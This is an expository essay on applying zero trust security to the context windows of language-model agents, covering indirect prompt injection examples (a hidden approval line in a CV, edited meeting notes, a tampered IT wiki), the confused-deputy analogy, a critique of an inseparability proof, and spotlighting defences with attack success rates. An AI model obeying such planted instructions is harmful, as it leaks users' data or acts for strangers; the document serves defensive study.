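# Zero trust security and the context window of language-model agents

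## What zero trust requires and how an agent reads its input

Zero trust is a computer security principle under which no user, device or program gains access merely because of where it is on a network or who owns it. A system checks each request before granting access, and it grants no more than the task needs. The principle developed around the networks of companies and government agencies, where the things to protect were files, databases and machines.

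A language-model agent is a newer kind of program that combines a language model, which produces text by predicting it piece by piece, with software that carries out the actions the model requests, such as searching a mailbox or sending a file. The agent's instructions and the material it retrieves reach the model in one stream of text. The model can therefore treat a sentence in a stranger's email as an instruction, even though the stranger has no authority over the agent. An ordinary access check will not catch this, because the agent had permission to open the email. Security researchers have proposed several designs that might apply zero trust to that stream, but they disagree about how much any of them can achieve.

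### Zero trust as NIST defines it

Organisations traditionally defended the outer edge of their networks. A firewall blocked outsiders, while employees who had logged in from inside could reach a broad range of files and services. An attacker who got past the edge had much the same access and could move from machine to machine, which security engineers call lateral movement. Remote work, employees' own laptops and cloud services then left many organisations with no single boundary to defend.

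*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea of zero trust to a US defence strategy called "black core", which secured individual transactions instead of the perimeter, and to the Jericho Forum, a group that publicised the limits of perimeter defence in 2004. John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, later coined the term "zero trust". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Zero Trust Architecture* as Special Publication 800-207, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still treats it as the field's reference document.

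Rose and colleagues define zero trust as a set of ideas "designed to minimize uncertainty in enforcing accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network that its owner views as compromised. "Least privilege" means the smallest set of permissions that will do the job, so a program that only has to read a file gets no right to change or delete it. "Per-request" means that the system decides on each request separately, even after the user has logged in. Viewing a network as compromised means designing it as if an attacker were already inside. Rose and colleagues write of minimising uncertainty because they do not think anyone can eliminate it. A zero trust architecture is their term for an organisation's plan to put these ideas into practice.

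They spell the plan out in seven tenets:

1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource that needs protection. An organisation may include employees' own devices if those can reach its systems.
2. All communication needs protection wherever it originates. A request from inside the office network has to meet the same requirements as one from outside.
3. Access covers one resource for one session, with the least privilege that will complete the task. Permission to use one resource does not carry over to another.
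4. A dynamic policy determines access. It takes account of what the system can observe about the user or program and the device, and it may also weigh past behaviour, the time of day or reports of attacks under way.
5. The organisation monitors the condition of all its devices and software and trusts none of them inherently. A machine with a known vulnerability may get less access, or none.
6. The system authenticates and authorises strictly before it allows access, and goes on doing so. It may check again in mid-session, for instance when the user asks for a new resource or behaves unusually.
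7. The organisation collects as much information as it can about its assets, its traffic and the requests it receives, and uses it to improve its policies.

Rose and colleagues present the tenets as an ideal and expect most organisations to mix zero trust with perimeter defence indefinitely. Even when fully implemented, the tenets concern who or what makes a request, the equipment used and the circumstances of the request. None of them requires a judgment on whether an approved program should act on a sentence in a document it has opened. This mattered little for most software in 2020, because a program such as a spreadsheet does not follow instructions written in English in its cells.

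### Checkpoints, trust zones and separate channels

In a zero trust system, a policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and a policy enforcement point lets it through or blocks it. Rose and colleagues divide the decision point into a policy engine, which makes the decision, and a policy administrator, which carries it out by sending commands to the enforcement point.

Suppose an employee with a company laptop wants to open the personnel database. Software on the laptop intercepts the request and forwards it to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine. The engine checks the request against the organisation's rules, its records about the employee and the state of the laptop. If the engine approves the request, the administrator sets up an encrypted connection between the laptop and a gateway directly in front of the database. The administrator can close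 the connection when the work is finished, the session times out or a security alert comes in.

The engine may require a request to satisfy every item on a list, or it may add up a weighted score and compare the total with a threshold. It may also judge each request alone or in light of the account's recent activity. Rose and colleagues illustrate the use of history with a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day and one day asks for more than 100. The officer is entitled to make each request, so only an engine that keeps a record of earlier requests will raise an alarm. They acknowledge that an attacker with valid credentials may still reach whatever the account can legitimately reach, as long as the pattern of requests stays close to normal.

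NIST calls the area behind each enforcement point an implicit trust zone, where the system trusts everything at least as much as the last checkpoint allowed. The standard example is an airport, where passengers who have passed security wait near the gates with airport staff and aircraft crew, and everyone in the boarding area is trusted. The zone exists because a checkpoint cannot apply policy beyond its own position in the flow of traffic. Screeners can examine what a traveller carries through the scanner, but they cannot control what the traveller later does at the gate. Zero trust moves checkpoints closer to the resources they guard. This shrinks the zone but does not remove it, because even a gateway close to the database leaves something beyond it unexamined.

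The architecture also separates two kinds of traffic. The control plane carries the system's own commands: access decisions, device configuration, and instructions to open or close a connection. The data plane carries the content of the organisation's work. In Rose and colleagues' design, the policy engine, the administrator and the enforcement points communicate over a network that ordinary machines cannot reach directly, and only the enforcement points exchange messages on both planes. If an employee downloads a report that contains a paragraph about how the firewall should be configured, that paragraph does not affect the firewall, because the report travels on the data plane and its text has no route to the channel that carries configuration commands.

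NIST also limits the tenets to work within an organisation or with its partners, so they do not cover anonymous public processes. Anyone may visit a public web page without credentials, and the organisation that runs the page cannot dictate the state of the visitor's computer. It can ask somewhat more of registered customers, such as a strong password. This limit concerns people who come to an organisation's services, whereas an agent retrieves text written by strangers. The agent's owner still faces a similar obstacle, because the author of a web page the agent reads has no account with the owner and there is no device to inspect.

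Rose and colleagues foresaw a version of the problem with agents. In a short passage on artificial intelligence and other software used to manage network security, they warn that an attacker who can interact with such a program might trick it into performing a task that the attacker lacks the privilege to perform. They also treat how such programs should authenticate themselves as an open question. They had in mind administrators' tools, which were a narrow class of software at the time. Language-model agents now routinely interact with text written by strangers.

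### The agent loop

A model's context window is all the text it reads when it produces its next output. In an application, the first part of that text usually comes from the developer. NIST (2025), in a taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems, calls this part the system prompt and gives the example of a financial assistant told to be helpful and concise. A user asks the assistant for a company's net income in a particular quarter. The application finds documents about the company's results and adds them to the context window with the question, and the model uses all of this text to write an answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The context window now contains text from the developer, the user and the people who wrote the documents.

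An agent runs a language model repeatedly and lets it act through tools. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, describes the sequence. The developer's software sends the model the user's message and a description of the available tools, including each tool's name and the form its inputs must take. The model replies with an answer or with a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and supplies values for its inputs. The software, not the model, carries out the requested operation, such as querying a database or writing a file. It then sends the model a new request containing the original messages, the tool call and the result. The model generates its next output from all of this, and the cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call.

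The context window thus grows with every round, and a tool's result from the second round is still there in the fifth. In Anthropic's interface, the software puts the result in a block marked as a tool result inside a user message, the same type of message that carries the user's own words. OpenAI's guide *Function calling* describes nearly the same steps, using a question about the weather in Paris. The software sends back the tool definitions, the original prompt, the tool call and the tool's output, and the model answers that it is 25 degrees. A temperature poses little risk, but a tool that fetches an email or a web page returns paragraphs that somebody else wrote, and they enter the context window by the same route.

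The developer does not always see each round of tool use. Anthropic runs web search and a few other tools on its own servers, and a single request may lead to several searches before the developer's application receives any response. By then, the model may have read a number of pages that neither the user nor the developer chose. For tools that the developer's own software runs, that software receives every call before executing it and can decline, so it is the natural place to apply the tenets to an agent's actions.

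### Indirect prompt injection

An attacker can exploit the loop without direct access to the agent. In indirect prompt injection, someone plants text in content that the model will retrieve, and the model follows it as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that the attack works because current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. In his example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve the application. The candidate has no login to the system and submits the CV through the usual channel.

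NIST's taxonomy separates indirect prompt injection from a direct prompting attack, in which the attacker is the system's primary user and types the malicious text into it. A common direct attack is the jailbreak, an attempt to get around the restrictions that a developer has placed on a model's output. Direct attackers need to be able to query the model, while indirect attackers need control over something the model will read. Users who jailbreak a model are working against its developer, whereas the third party behind an indirect attack often harms the user, perhaps by falsifying a summary or leaking private mail.

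The distinction matters in practice for zero trust. NIST's list of responses to direct attacks includes logging what users do, verifying their identity and banning those who appear malicious, all of which assume the attacker has an account. These measures do very little against a person who edited a web page that the agent later read, because the account that made the request belongs to an innocent user.

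Researchers use the term "prompt injection" differently. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) mentions the distinction in a footnote and then uses the term for both kinds. The broad usage suits the paper, since some of its designs also have to handle hostile users. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) reserves "jailbreaking" for attempts to make a model violate its safety policies. It defines prompt injection more broadly, as causing a model or application to treat content under an attacker's control as instructions. The indirect form may arrive in a document, an email, a code repository or the result of a tool. The survey adds that one attacker may combine roles, starting as an ordinary user and later altering a public page in the hope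 that an agent will retrieve it. Prompt injection in the narrower sense, where the user is honest but the retrieved text is malicious, is the harder problem for a scheme that relies on checking who is making a request.

*Attestation is All You Need* (2026), a paper on agents in high-performance computing, says that existing zero trust deployments concentrate on who is requesting access and in what context. It calls this necessary but insufficient for agents, since an agent can be legitimate, authenticate itself correctly and still depart from its authorised task after reading hostile input. Stronger credentials would not solve this problem, because they would only confirm more firmly that the request came from the agent.

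### A document for Bob

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, reproduces an example of an office task from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a Google DeepMind paper that introduced a protective system called CaMeL. A user asks an assistant, "Can you send Bob the document he requested in our last meeting?" and adds that the meeting notes contain Bob's email address and the name of the document.

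The assistant has to find the most recent meeting notes and extract the document's name and Bob's address from them. It must then fetch the document from the user's online drive and send it to that address. In the ordinary agent loop, this takes a few rounds, with one tool call to find the notes, another to fetch the document and a third to send it.

The request doesn't include the document's name or the address, so the assistant has to read the notes to do what the user wants. It can't treat the notes as background, because one value in them determines which file leaves the drive and another determines who receives it.

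Suppose someone other than the user can edit the notes, as colleagues often can with a shared file. That person needs no access to the assistant, the drive or the user's mail account. The assistant has permission to read the notes, open files on the drive and send mail, and the user has asked it to do all three. When it writes the tool call that sends the document, its context window holds the developer's system prompt, the user's request and the full text of the notes, including anything the other editor added.

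## Whether text inside a context window can be verified

The owner might reasonably want the meeting notes verified before the assistant sends Bob his document. Verifying them could mean checking that they are authentic (they come from the person or place they appear to come from), that they are true, that they are harmless to read, or that their author has the authority to instruct the assistant. A text can easily have one of these properties without the others.

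### Authentic, true, harmless, authorised

Existing security tools handle authenticity best. A digital signature, for example, shows that a message came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody changed it on the way. *Attestation is All You Need* mentions SP 800-207A, a supplement that extends NIST's zero trust guidance to the identities of individual services in cloud applications and the connections between them.

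A signature can show that a file is authentic, but not that its contents are true. If a colleague's signed notes give Bob's old address, the address is wrong even though the signature is valid. Checking the address requires a second source, such as the company directory. For much of what an agent reads on the web, the agent's owner has no better source to compare it with.

Developers usually try to ensure that text is harmless with a filter, a program that examines the text before the model reads it and rejects anything that looks dangerous. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that some models have no adequate filter. They assume that a filter has to run faster than the model it protects, since otherwise the owner could use the filter in the model's place. They describe a model that has time to uncover a harmful request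 in a prompt that would look ordinary to any faster filter. The proof depends on a common but unproven assumption in cryptography, and Ball and colleagues concede that their model's behavior may be contrived. The proof doesn't establish how well filters work with the models people actually use.

Authority differs from the other properties because nothing in the text can supply it. Authorisation belongs to the deployment context, meaning who runs the system and what they have allowed (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026, *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*). The words "send the report to finance" are an order when the user types them but information when they appear on a web page.

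A supplier the user has known for years emails an invoice and asks the user to forward last year's contract to her new accountant. The signature and address are genuine, and she really has hired an accountant. The user has asked the assistant only to summarise the morning's mail. If the assistant forwards the contract, it follows an instruction from someone who was entitled to write to the user but not to direct the user's software. The user might well agree to the request after reading the summary, but that is the user's decision. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, covers nearly this case. When a user shares an email that contains instructions, the model should take their presence into account but not follow them directly.

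OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks the sources of instructions its models receive. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by system, developer and user messages in that order. Tool outputs and quoted text have no authority by default, but a higher-ranking source can delegate some to them, and users often do so implicitly. For example, someone who asks a coding assistant to add a feature normally expects it to follow the instructions in the project's README file. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training agents to resist prompt injection, gives the example of a tool result containing a request for a confirmation code from the user's inbox. An agent that ignored every instruction in retrieved text could not finish that task.

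Delegating authority to a source can also go wrong when the source is the one the user intended. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the assistant to follow the IT department's instructions on the company wiki, but an intruder has added instructions to the page that would weaken the company's security. OpenAI wants the model to notice that these are strange instructions for an IT department and ask before doing anything, which leaves the judgment to the same model that the intruder is trying to influence.

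### An argument that zero trust stops at the window

The case against applying zero trust inside the context window has three premises. First, zero trust requires checking a piece of text before it takes effect. Second, text takes effect as soon as the model reads it. Third, the model enforces no boundary between instructions and data, so text cannot be checked while the model is reading it. If these premises are right, text cannot be checked once it has entered the window.

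The requirement for a check comes more or less directly from Rose and colleagues, who want authorisation to precede access. They were writing about requests for resources, however, and text in a file leads to no request until a program acts on it. Bhattarai and Vu supply a version for text. By their definition, a system separates commands from data if a trusted part of it classifies each input as one or the other, using an authenticated channel or a fixed property of the format. It must never classify by what the text seems to mean, because an attacker controls that. The system must be able to check the classification before it executes anything, and nothing an attacker writes may change it. No input classified as data may trigger an operation reserved for commands. All of this must happen before the operation, which may come some time after the model has read the text.

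The premise about reading is correct in that a planted sentence can influence the model's output as soon as it enters the window. It is open to challenge because a tool call does nothing until the surrounding software executes it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, treats the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. Under its definition, a prohibited action that the surrounding software blocks before execution is not a security violation. A check just before execution would therefore come in time, even if planted text had already influenced the model.

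This reply works only for effects that pass through a tool. If a planted sentence distorts a summary, the user reads the distorted summary and there is no tool call to block. Permitted actions can also cause harm, since a rule that allows the assistant to send mail without further conditions also allows it to send the wrong file to the wrong person. Bhattarai and Vu accept a similar limit on their own design, which aims to stop forbidden actions. Under that design, a model may still suggest something unsafe, and a user with permission to send mail may still send something harmful.

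The remaining claim is that the model enforces no boundary. Developers' software does mark where text comes from by wrapping each message in role tags that label it as system, user or tool text, and companies train models to give some roles priority over others. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how far these tags shape a model's internal representations, the numbers it computes from the text. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier to recover the tag from those numbers. They then applied the classifier to text from 200 real conversations in each of four models. Even when they had relabelled the users' messages as tool output, the classifier gave the messages a 76 to 88 per cent probability of being user text and at most a 20 per cent probability of being tool output.

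The four models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so larger ones may differ, and how a model represents text does not establish whether it will follow an instruction in that text. But the tags were only one clue among several, and writing style was a stronger one. This is good support for the premise for standard models, though it doesn't show what a differently built model would do.

The argument therefore proves less than intended. No check on text inside a standard model's context window can guarantee how the model will respond, but developers can check text before it enters the window and actions before the agent takes them. In zero trust terms, the window is an implicit trust zone. It is an unusually bad one because it holds the developer's instructions together with a stranger's email, and engineers cannot shrink it in the usual way, by moving a checkpoint further in.

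### Why databases have a fix

David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote about prompt injection in December 2025. He mainly wanted to correct security professionals who thought it was a new version of SQL injection and expected the same fix to work.

Programs query databases in a language called SQL. A carelessly written website builds a query by joining its own SQL to whatever a visitor types into a form. If the visitor's text is itself valid SQL, the database may execute it, which can expose or alter everything stored there. Parameterised queries prevent this. The programmer writes the query with gaps in it, and the program sends the visitor's text separately as a value for one of the gaps. The database engine takes the command only from the query and treats the value as data to store or compare, so nobody has to recognise malicious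 input.

The cure for SQL injection works because a database engine handles commands and values differently. David C argues that a language model makes no such distinction. It predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, regardless of who wrote it. Developers can try to detect injections, train the model to prioritize instructions, or mark which text is data, but he sees these as attempts to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it. They may make an attack less likely to work, but he tells readers to beware of any product that claims to stop prompt injection. He is also wary of lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can reword in endless ways. He doesn't prove that a complete fix is impossible, but writes that there is "a good chance" nobody will find one.

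The comparison omits that parameterised queries protect the structure of a command but don't check whether its values are true. A visitor can still enter a false name, and the database will store it. This hardly affects the database engine, which never has to interpret the name, but an agent has to interpret what it reads. An exact equivalent of the parameterised query would stop the meeting notes from adding a command, but the notes would still determine who receives Bob's document.

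Agents also need to follow some instructions that they load while working. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives the examples of tool descriptions and downloadable add-ons, which are useful only if the model follows them. Web browsers similarly need to run scripts that a page loads from elsewhere, but most of these scripts come from a stated address over an encrypted connection, and the browser can restrict what they do. According to the paper, current agents lack both safeguards, because it is hard to establish where an instruction came from and the available limits on what it may do are at best probabilistic. Databases don't have this problem because websites never need to run SQL contained in user input, such as a visitor's name.

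### The confused deputy

David C suggests a different comparison, with the confused deputy. A confused deputy is a program that has been induced to use its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a short account of an accident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about its own use in a file in its home directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write to files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and named it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the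 write because the compiler had permission, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

Hardy finds a problem with each of the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write to any file in its home directory, but somebody with legitimate access might want output there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files and would later hold more. Tymshare did add a way for the compiler to declare whether it was using its own authority or the customer's, but some applications needed more than two authorities, and the system had to protect more than files. The last time Hardy wrote out the rule for whether a program could open a file, it contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

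He says the accident happened because the customer supplied the file's name while the compiler supplied the permission. His remedy is the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The compiler would write the output using a capability from the customer, and the statistics using a capability of its own. Customers could not hand over a capability for the billing file unless they already had one, so the system would need no rules about names.

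The assistant is in much the same position as the compiler. Whoever edits the meeting notes supplies a file name, and the assistant opens that file using the user's permissions. Hardy's customer also supplied only data, in the form of a file name where the compiler expected one. The accident would therefore have happened even if the system had kept instructions and data perfectly apart. The confused deputy is a better comparison than SQL injection because it covers false values as well as injected commands.

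Capabilities are hard to apply to a language model. The compiler wrote statistics and debugging output with separate pieces of code, so a programmer could attach the right capability to each. A model has no such separation. It produces a tool call from the whole window, and the call does not record whether the file name came from the user or from someone who edited the notes. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable". Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks they can only make a language model's confusion less likely and limit the damage. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he says the job may not suit a language model. Some measures limit what a confused model can do, though they do not make it less confused. Software outside the model can hold the capabilities and release very few of them. David C also endorses a related rule under which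 the model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading.

### The inseparability theorem

In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) try to formalize this view. They start from a model's first step, which converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, using the same conversion for all text. The word "send" becomes the same list whether it appears in the developer's system prompt or in a stranger's email, so the list contains no information about who wrote the word.

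They also measured how much the two vocabularies overlap, using system prompts from public collections and 50,000 user messages from a chat dataset. They ran the test with the tokenisers (the programs that cut text into tokens) of three model families. Between 61.5 and 82.3 per cent of the tokens in the system prompts also appeared in the user messages.

The proposed security property, Semantic-Faithful Control, concerns a model's consequential decisions: whether to refuse, whether to authorise a tool call, which policy to route a request to, and whether to write to memory. Let *s* be the trusted instructions, *u* the untrusted text, and *Y*(*s*, *u*) the probabilities with which the model makes each possible decision. The model has the property if *Y*(*s*, *u*) = *Y*(*s*, *u′*) whenever *u* and *u′* mean the same thing for the task. Untrusted text may influence a decision through its meaning,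 as when a model refuses a harmful request, but changing only its spelling, language or formatting must not affect the decision.

Part of the proof concerns provenance. Suppose someone sees only the model's internal representation of a piece of text and has to guess whether the text was trusted or untrusted, with each equally likely. The best strategy is to pick whichever source produces that representation more often. This still gives wrong answers wherever the two sources overlap, and the minimum error is

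½(1 − TV)

where TV is the total variation distance between the representations of trusted and untrusted text. TV is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. At 0 the guesser is wrong half the time, as with a coin toss. At 0.98 the error is half of 0.02, or 1 per cent, and it disappears only when TV is exactly 1.

Pant and colleagues then examine how the model's attention mechanism handles untrusted text. The mechanism builds each new representation as a weighted sum over the tokens so far, so untrusted tokens that receive any weight contribute to the representation behind the model's decisions. A model that gave them no weight could not answer a question about an untrusted document. The rest of the proof concerns training, which can include only some of the unlimited wordings of a single meaning. Correct behaviour in training therefore does not guarantee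 correct behaviour on the other wordings. They conclude that no mechanism working solely inside the shared representations can guarantee Semantic-Faithful Control, and so no such mechanism can perfectly prevent prompt injection.

### Weak points in the proof

The error formula is a standard result in statistics, but it is doubtful whether TV is below 1. It is for raw embeddings, since the two occurrences of "send" are identical. But a model's decisions depend on contextual representations, which it computes layer by layer from each token, its position and the surrounding text, and these will usually differ between the two occurrences. Pant and colleagues assume that the contextual representations of instructions and users' text overlap. They argue that otherwise the model could not process both in the same space, but this does not follow. One number in each representation could encode where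 the text came from while the others encoded its meaning, so the two groups could share a space without overlapping.

They compared representations of 300 system prompts and 300 user messages inside Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. The maximum mean discrepancy between the two groups was about 0.61 at the input layer, 0.91 at layer 8 and 0.76 at the final layer they examined. This measure cannot replace TV in the formula, because two groups can be entirely separate and still have a middling discrepancy. The system prompts also differed from the user messages in subject and style, so the figures do not isolate the effect of origin. Ye and colleagues provide better evidence, because they kept the text the same and changed only the tag. Even so, a classifier's failure to detect the tag does not prove that no classifier could.

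An error above zero is also not necessarily exploitable. A 1 per cent error is an average, and the mistakes might all fall on phrases that could never make an agent act. The attacker needs text that the model mistakes for trusted and that also leads to a particular action. But a low average is only limited reassurance, because attackers choose their text and can try again. Pant and colleagues give a version of the bound for an adversary who chooses text to minimise TV. They expect the error to rise as the adversary's resources grow, but acknowledge that they have not proved it.

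The security property also only loosely matches resistance to prompt injection. It requires a model to treat rewordings alike, so a model that obeyed every planted instruction, however phrased, would satisfy it. In other respects the property is stricter than necessary. It compares exact probabilities, so a model that refused a planted instruction 99.9 per cent of the time in one wording and 99.8 per cent in another would violate it, even though the difference would do little harm. A theorem about the property therefore does not settle whether a model can resist injection.

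The last step of the proof also goes too far. Pant and colleagues show that finite training cannot guarantee equal treatment of wording that was not in the training data, then conclude that the equality fails for that wording. But the model might still handle it correctly, just as children who learn addition from a limited number of sums can add numbers they have never seen. The proof gives a reason not to rely on training as a guarantee, which is a weaker result than showing that equal treatment is impossible.

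Their behavioural test is consistent with the weaker reading. They tried five known kinds of injection on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and both models refused every time. The injected text changed the length and phrasing of the replies, but they accept that this does not violate the property as they define it. For actual violations, they rely on earlier research in which adding meaningless text to a request made models comply where they had previously refused.

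Other impossibility results also depend heavily on their assumptions. Bhattarai and Vu sketch a proof that if a system identifies commands only by a text's content, an attacker can write text that the system mistakes for a command. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) concerns programs that screen or rewrite prompts before the model reads them, and assumes that the space of prompts is continuous.

### Architectures the theorem exempts

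Pant and colleagues list several designs that the theorem does not cover. A system may process trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders that interact only through restricted interfaces. It may be built so that untrusted tokens cannot enter the attention that feeds its control decisions, or it may leave decisions about tools, policy and memory to an engine outside the model. They also exempt any architecture in which each embedding carries a permanent tag of its origin that no user can write and no layer can change. They cite ASIDE, which gives instructions and data different embeddings, as an early example.

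The outside engine matters most for existing agents, because a developer can add one without rebuilding the model. Even if the theorem fully applies to the model, an agent that sends all its tool calls through the engine can still refuse calls that its policy forbids.

The exemption for permanent tags is harder to justify. A tag would eliminate errors in recovering provenance, but untrusted text would still feed into the model's decisions, and the model would still have to learn from a finite number of examples how to treat text with that tag. Pant and colleagues raise the same objection to relying on a token's position in the window, arguing that untrusted text would still enter the computation behind the decision even if position perfectly revealed every token's origin. A model could therefore forward the contract even with a perfect record that the email came from the supplier.

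## Marking untrusted text with spotlighting

Developers can use spotlighting to try to show a model which text is untrusted, even if the model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. The developer's software alters the untrusted text before it enters the context window. In the system prompt, the developer explains the alteration and tells the model not to obey anything in the altered text. Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft described the method in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). Spotlighting requires no retraining, so developers can use it with a model that another company owns and runs.

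### Delimiting, datamarking and encoding

Hines and colleagues describe three forms, using the example of an application that summarises a document.

Delimiting marks the start and end of the document without changing its text. The software puts `<<` before the document and `>>` after it, and the system prompt tells the model never to obey instructions between those symbols.

Datamarking inserts a mark throughout the untrusted text. In the example, the software replaces every space with a caret, so one sentence begins `In^this^manner^Cosette^traversed`. The system prompt explains what the caret means. With datamarking, there is a mark at every word, even in a long document where the nearest delimiter may be thousands of words away.

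Encoding rewrites the whole text in a format such as Base64, a standard way of representing any data with letters, digits and a few symbols. In Base64, the name Cosette becomes `Q29zZXR0ZQ==`. More capable language models can read this without a separate decoding program. The system prompt contains instructions to decode and summarise the document, and not to change task in response to anything in it.

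Hines and colleagues advise against delimiting. They tell developers to assume that an outsider will learn the system prompt, including any fixed delimiter. Software can reduce this risk by choosing a new random delimiter for each request. If the delimiter has *k* characters drawn from a set of *N*, an outsider has one chance in *N*ᵏ of guessing it. *No More, No Less* (2026), a paper on command-line agents, used delimiters of twelve random hexadecimal characters, which allows 16¹² possibilities, or about 281 trillion. Hines and colleagues still prefer the other two forms of spotlighting, which did better in their tests and are also easy to add.

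### The 2024 results

Hines and colleagues generated 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing planted text that told the model to drop its task and reply with a single keyword. They counted an attack as successful only if the keyword replaced the answer, so a proper summary that also mentioned the keyword counted as a failed attack. They tested OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, all now several generations old.

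With no defence, about 60 per cent of the attacks on GPT-3.5-Turbo succeeded when it summarised documents. A written warning with no marking made almost no difference, while delimiters roughly halved the success rate. In the datamarking test, the rate fell from about 50 per cent to 3.1 per cent, and with encoding it fell to 0.0 per cent. When the same model answered questions about a document, the rate was 8.0 per cent with datamarking and 1.8 per cent with encoding. GPT-4 had a lower rate on question answering, at 1.0 per cent with datamarking.

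Datamarking did not measurably lower scores on four standard language tests, which included answering questions and judging whether film reviews were favourable. When text was encoded in base64, GPT-4 still did well on most of the tests, but GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores dropped sharply, and it sometimes made decoding mistakes or invented content. Hines and colleagues therefore recommend encoding only for the most capable models, and at least datamarking for the rest.

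The best encoding figures, 0.0 and 1.8 per cent, come from GPT-3.5-Turbo, which could not read encoded text reliably. A model that garbles a document will probably also garble any instruction planted in it, so some of the apparent protection may come from poor reading. The tests also involved no tools and relied on a keyword, which is easy to score but very different from an agent sending somebody's files to a stranger.

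### Google DeepMind's tests on Gemini

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested spotlighting on models that could use tools. In one set-up, the model could read and send email, and its context window contained a fictional user's passport number. An attack succeeded only if the model made a correctly formed tool call that sent the number to the attacker. Three automated methods produced the attacks, which were not tuned to the defence in these tests.

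Without a defence, the attacks succeeded against Gemini 1.5 Flash between 82 and 98 per cent of the time, depending on the method. Spotlighting cut this to between 0 and 3 per cent, partly because the model often returned an empty reply. This happened in 44 and 68 per cent of cases under two of the three methods, which protected the passport number but left the user without a summary. Shi and colleagues saw no significant increase in empty replies on ordinary email. Gemini 1.5 Pro rarely returned empty replies, and it was less well protected, with attack success rates of 3, 9 and 33 per cent.

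Spotlighting protected Gemini 2.0 much less than it had protected Gemini 1.5 Flash a year earlier. In a similar test with calendar events, nearly every attack worked on the undefended model, and with spotlighting the three success rates were 13, 18 and 75 per cent. The change of task may explain some of the difference, but Shi and colleagues found that defences often gave contrary results on the two versions, and they want developers to repeat the evaluation for each new model.

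### What the mark does to the text

The Gemini team's version of datamarking inserts a special token after every eight characters of an email's sender, subject and body, even in the middle of a word. In the sentence about Cosette, the second mark would land inside her name, after the C. A tokeniser normally turns a common word into one or two tokens, but a mark in the middle splits the word into different, less familiar pieces. Marking roughly doubles the length of the text in tokens, adding 100 to 200 tokens to a typical request.

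Shi and colleagues varied the details of the method and concluded that it worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the planted text. The model became less likely to act on that text but could still summarise the email. The researchers expect the method to give less protection in Chinese and Japanese, where a single character can carry the meaning of a word.

Hines and colleagues wanted the mark to show the model where the text came from, so that the model would decline to take orders from it. On the Gemini team's account, though, the mark mostly makes a planted sentence look less like the instructions that the model has learned to follow. If so, the mark is a statistical cue that makes the model less likely to obey the sentence, not a label that the model enforces. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell's experiments with role tags are consistent with this, since the official tag influenced the model's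 internal representations less than the style of the writing did.

The 2024 results fit either explanation. Datamarking signals the text's origin more often than delimiting does, but it also changes more of the tokens, and encoding changes nearly all of them. Hines and colleagues suggest that marking may push untrusted text into a different region of the model's internal representations, but they say they don't clearly understand why it helps. Shi and colleagues based their conclusion on one family of models and a summarisation task, so other models may respond to marks for other reasons.

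If the mark is only a cue, its strength may change as models change. A more capable model can more easily read text with marks scattered through it, including any instruction in that text. It may also be better at following the notice in the system prompt. Nobody can tell in advance which effect will be larger, which is a good reason to follow the Gemini team's advice about retesting.

### Measurements from 2026

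Recent tests on agents mostly use delimiters, the form of spotlighting Hines and colleagues advised against. One reason is that the other forms alter text the agent may need to edit. *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026) studies agents that keep notes in files and later read and edit them. Carets or base64 in the notes would break those edits, so the paper's version of spotlighting wraps each file in delimiters and leaves its contents unchanged.

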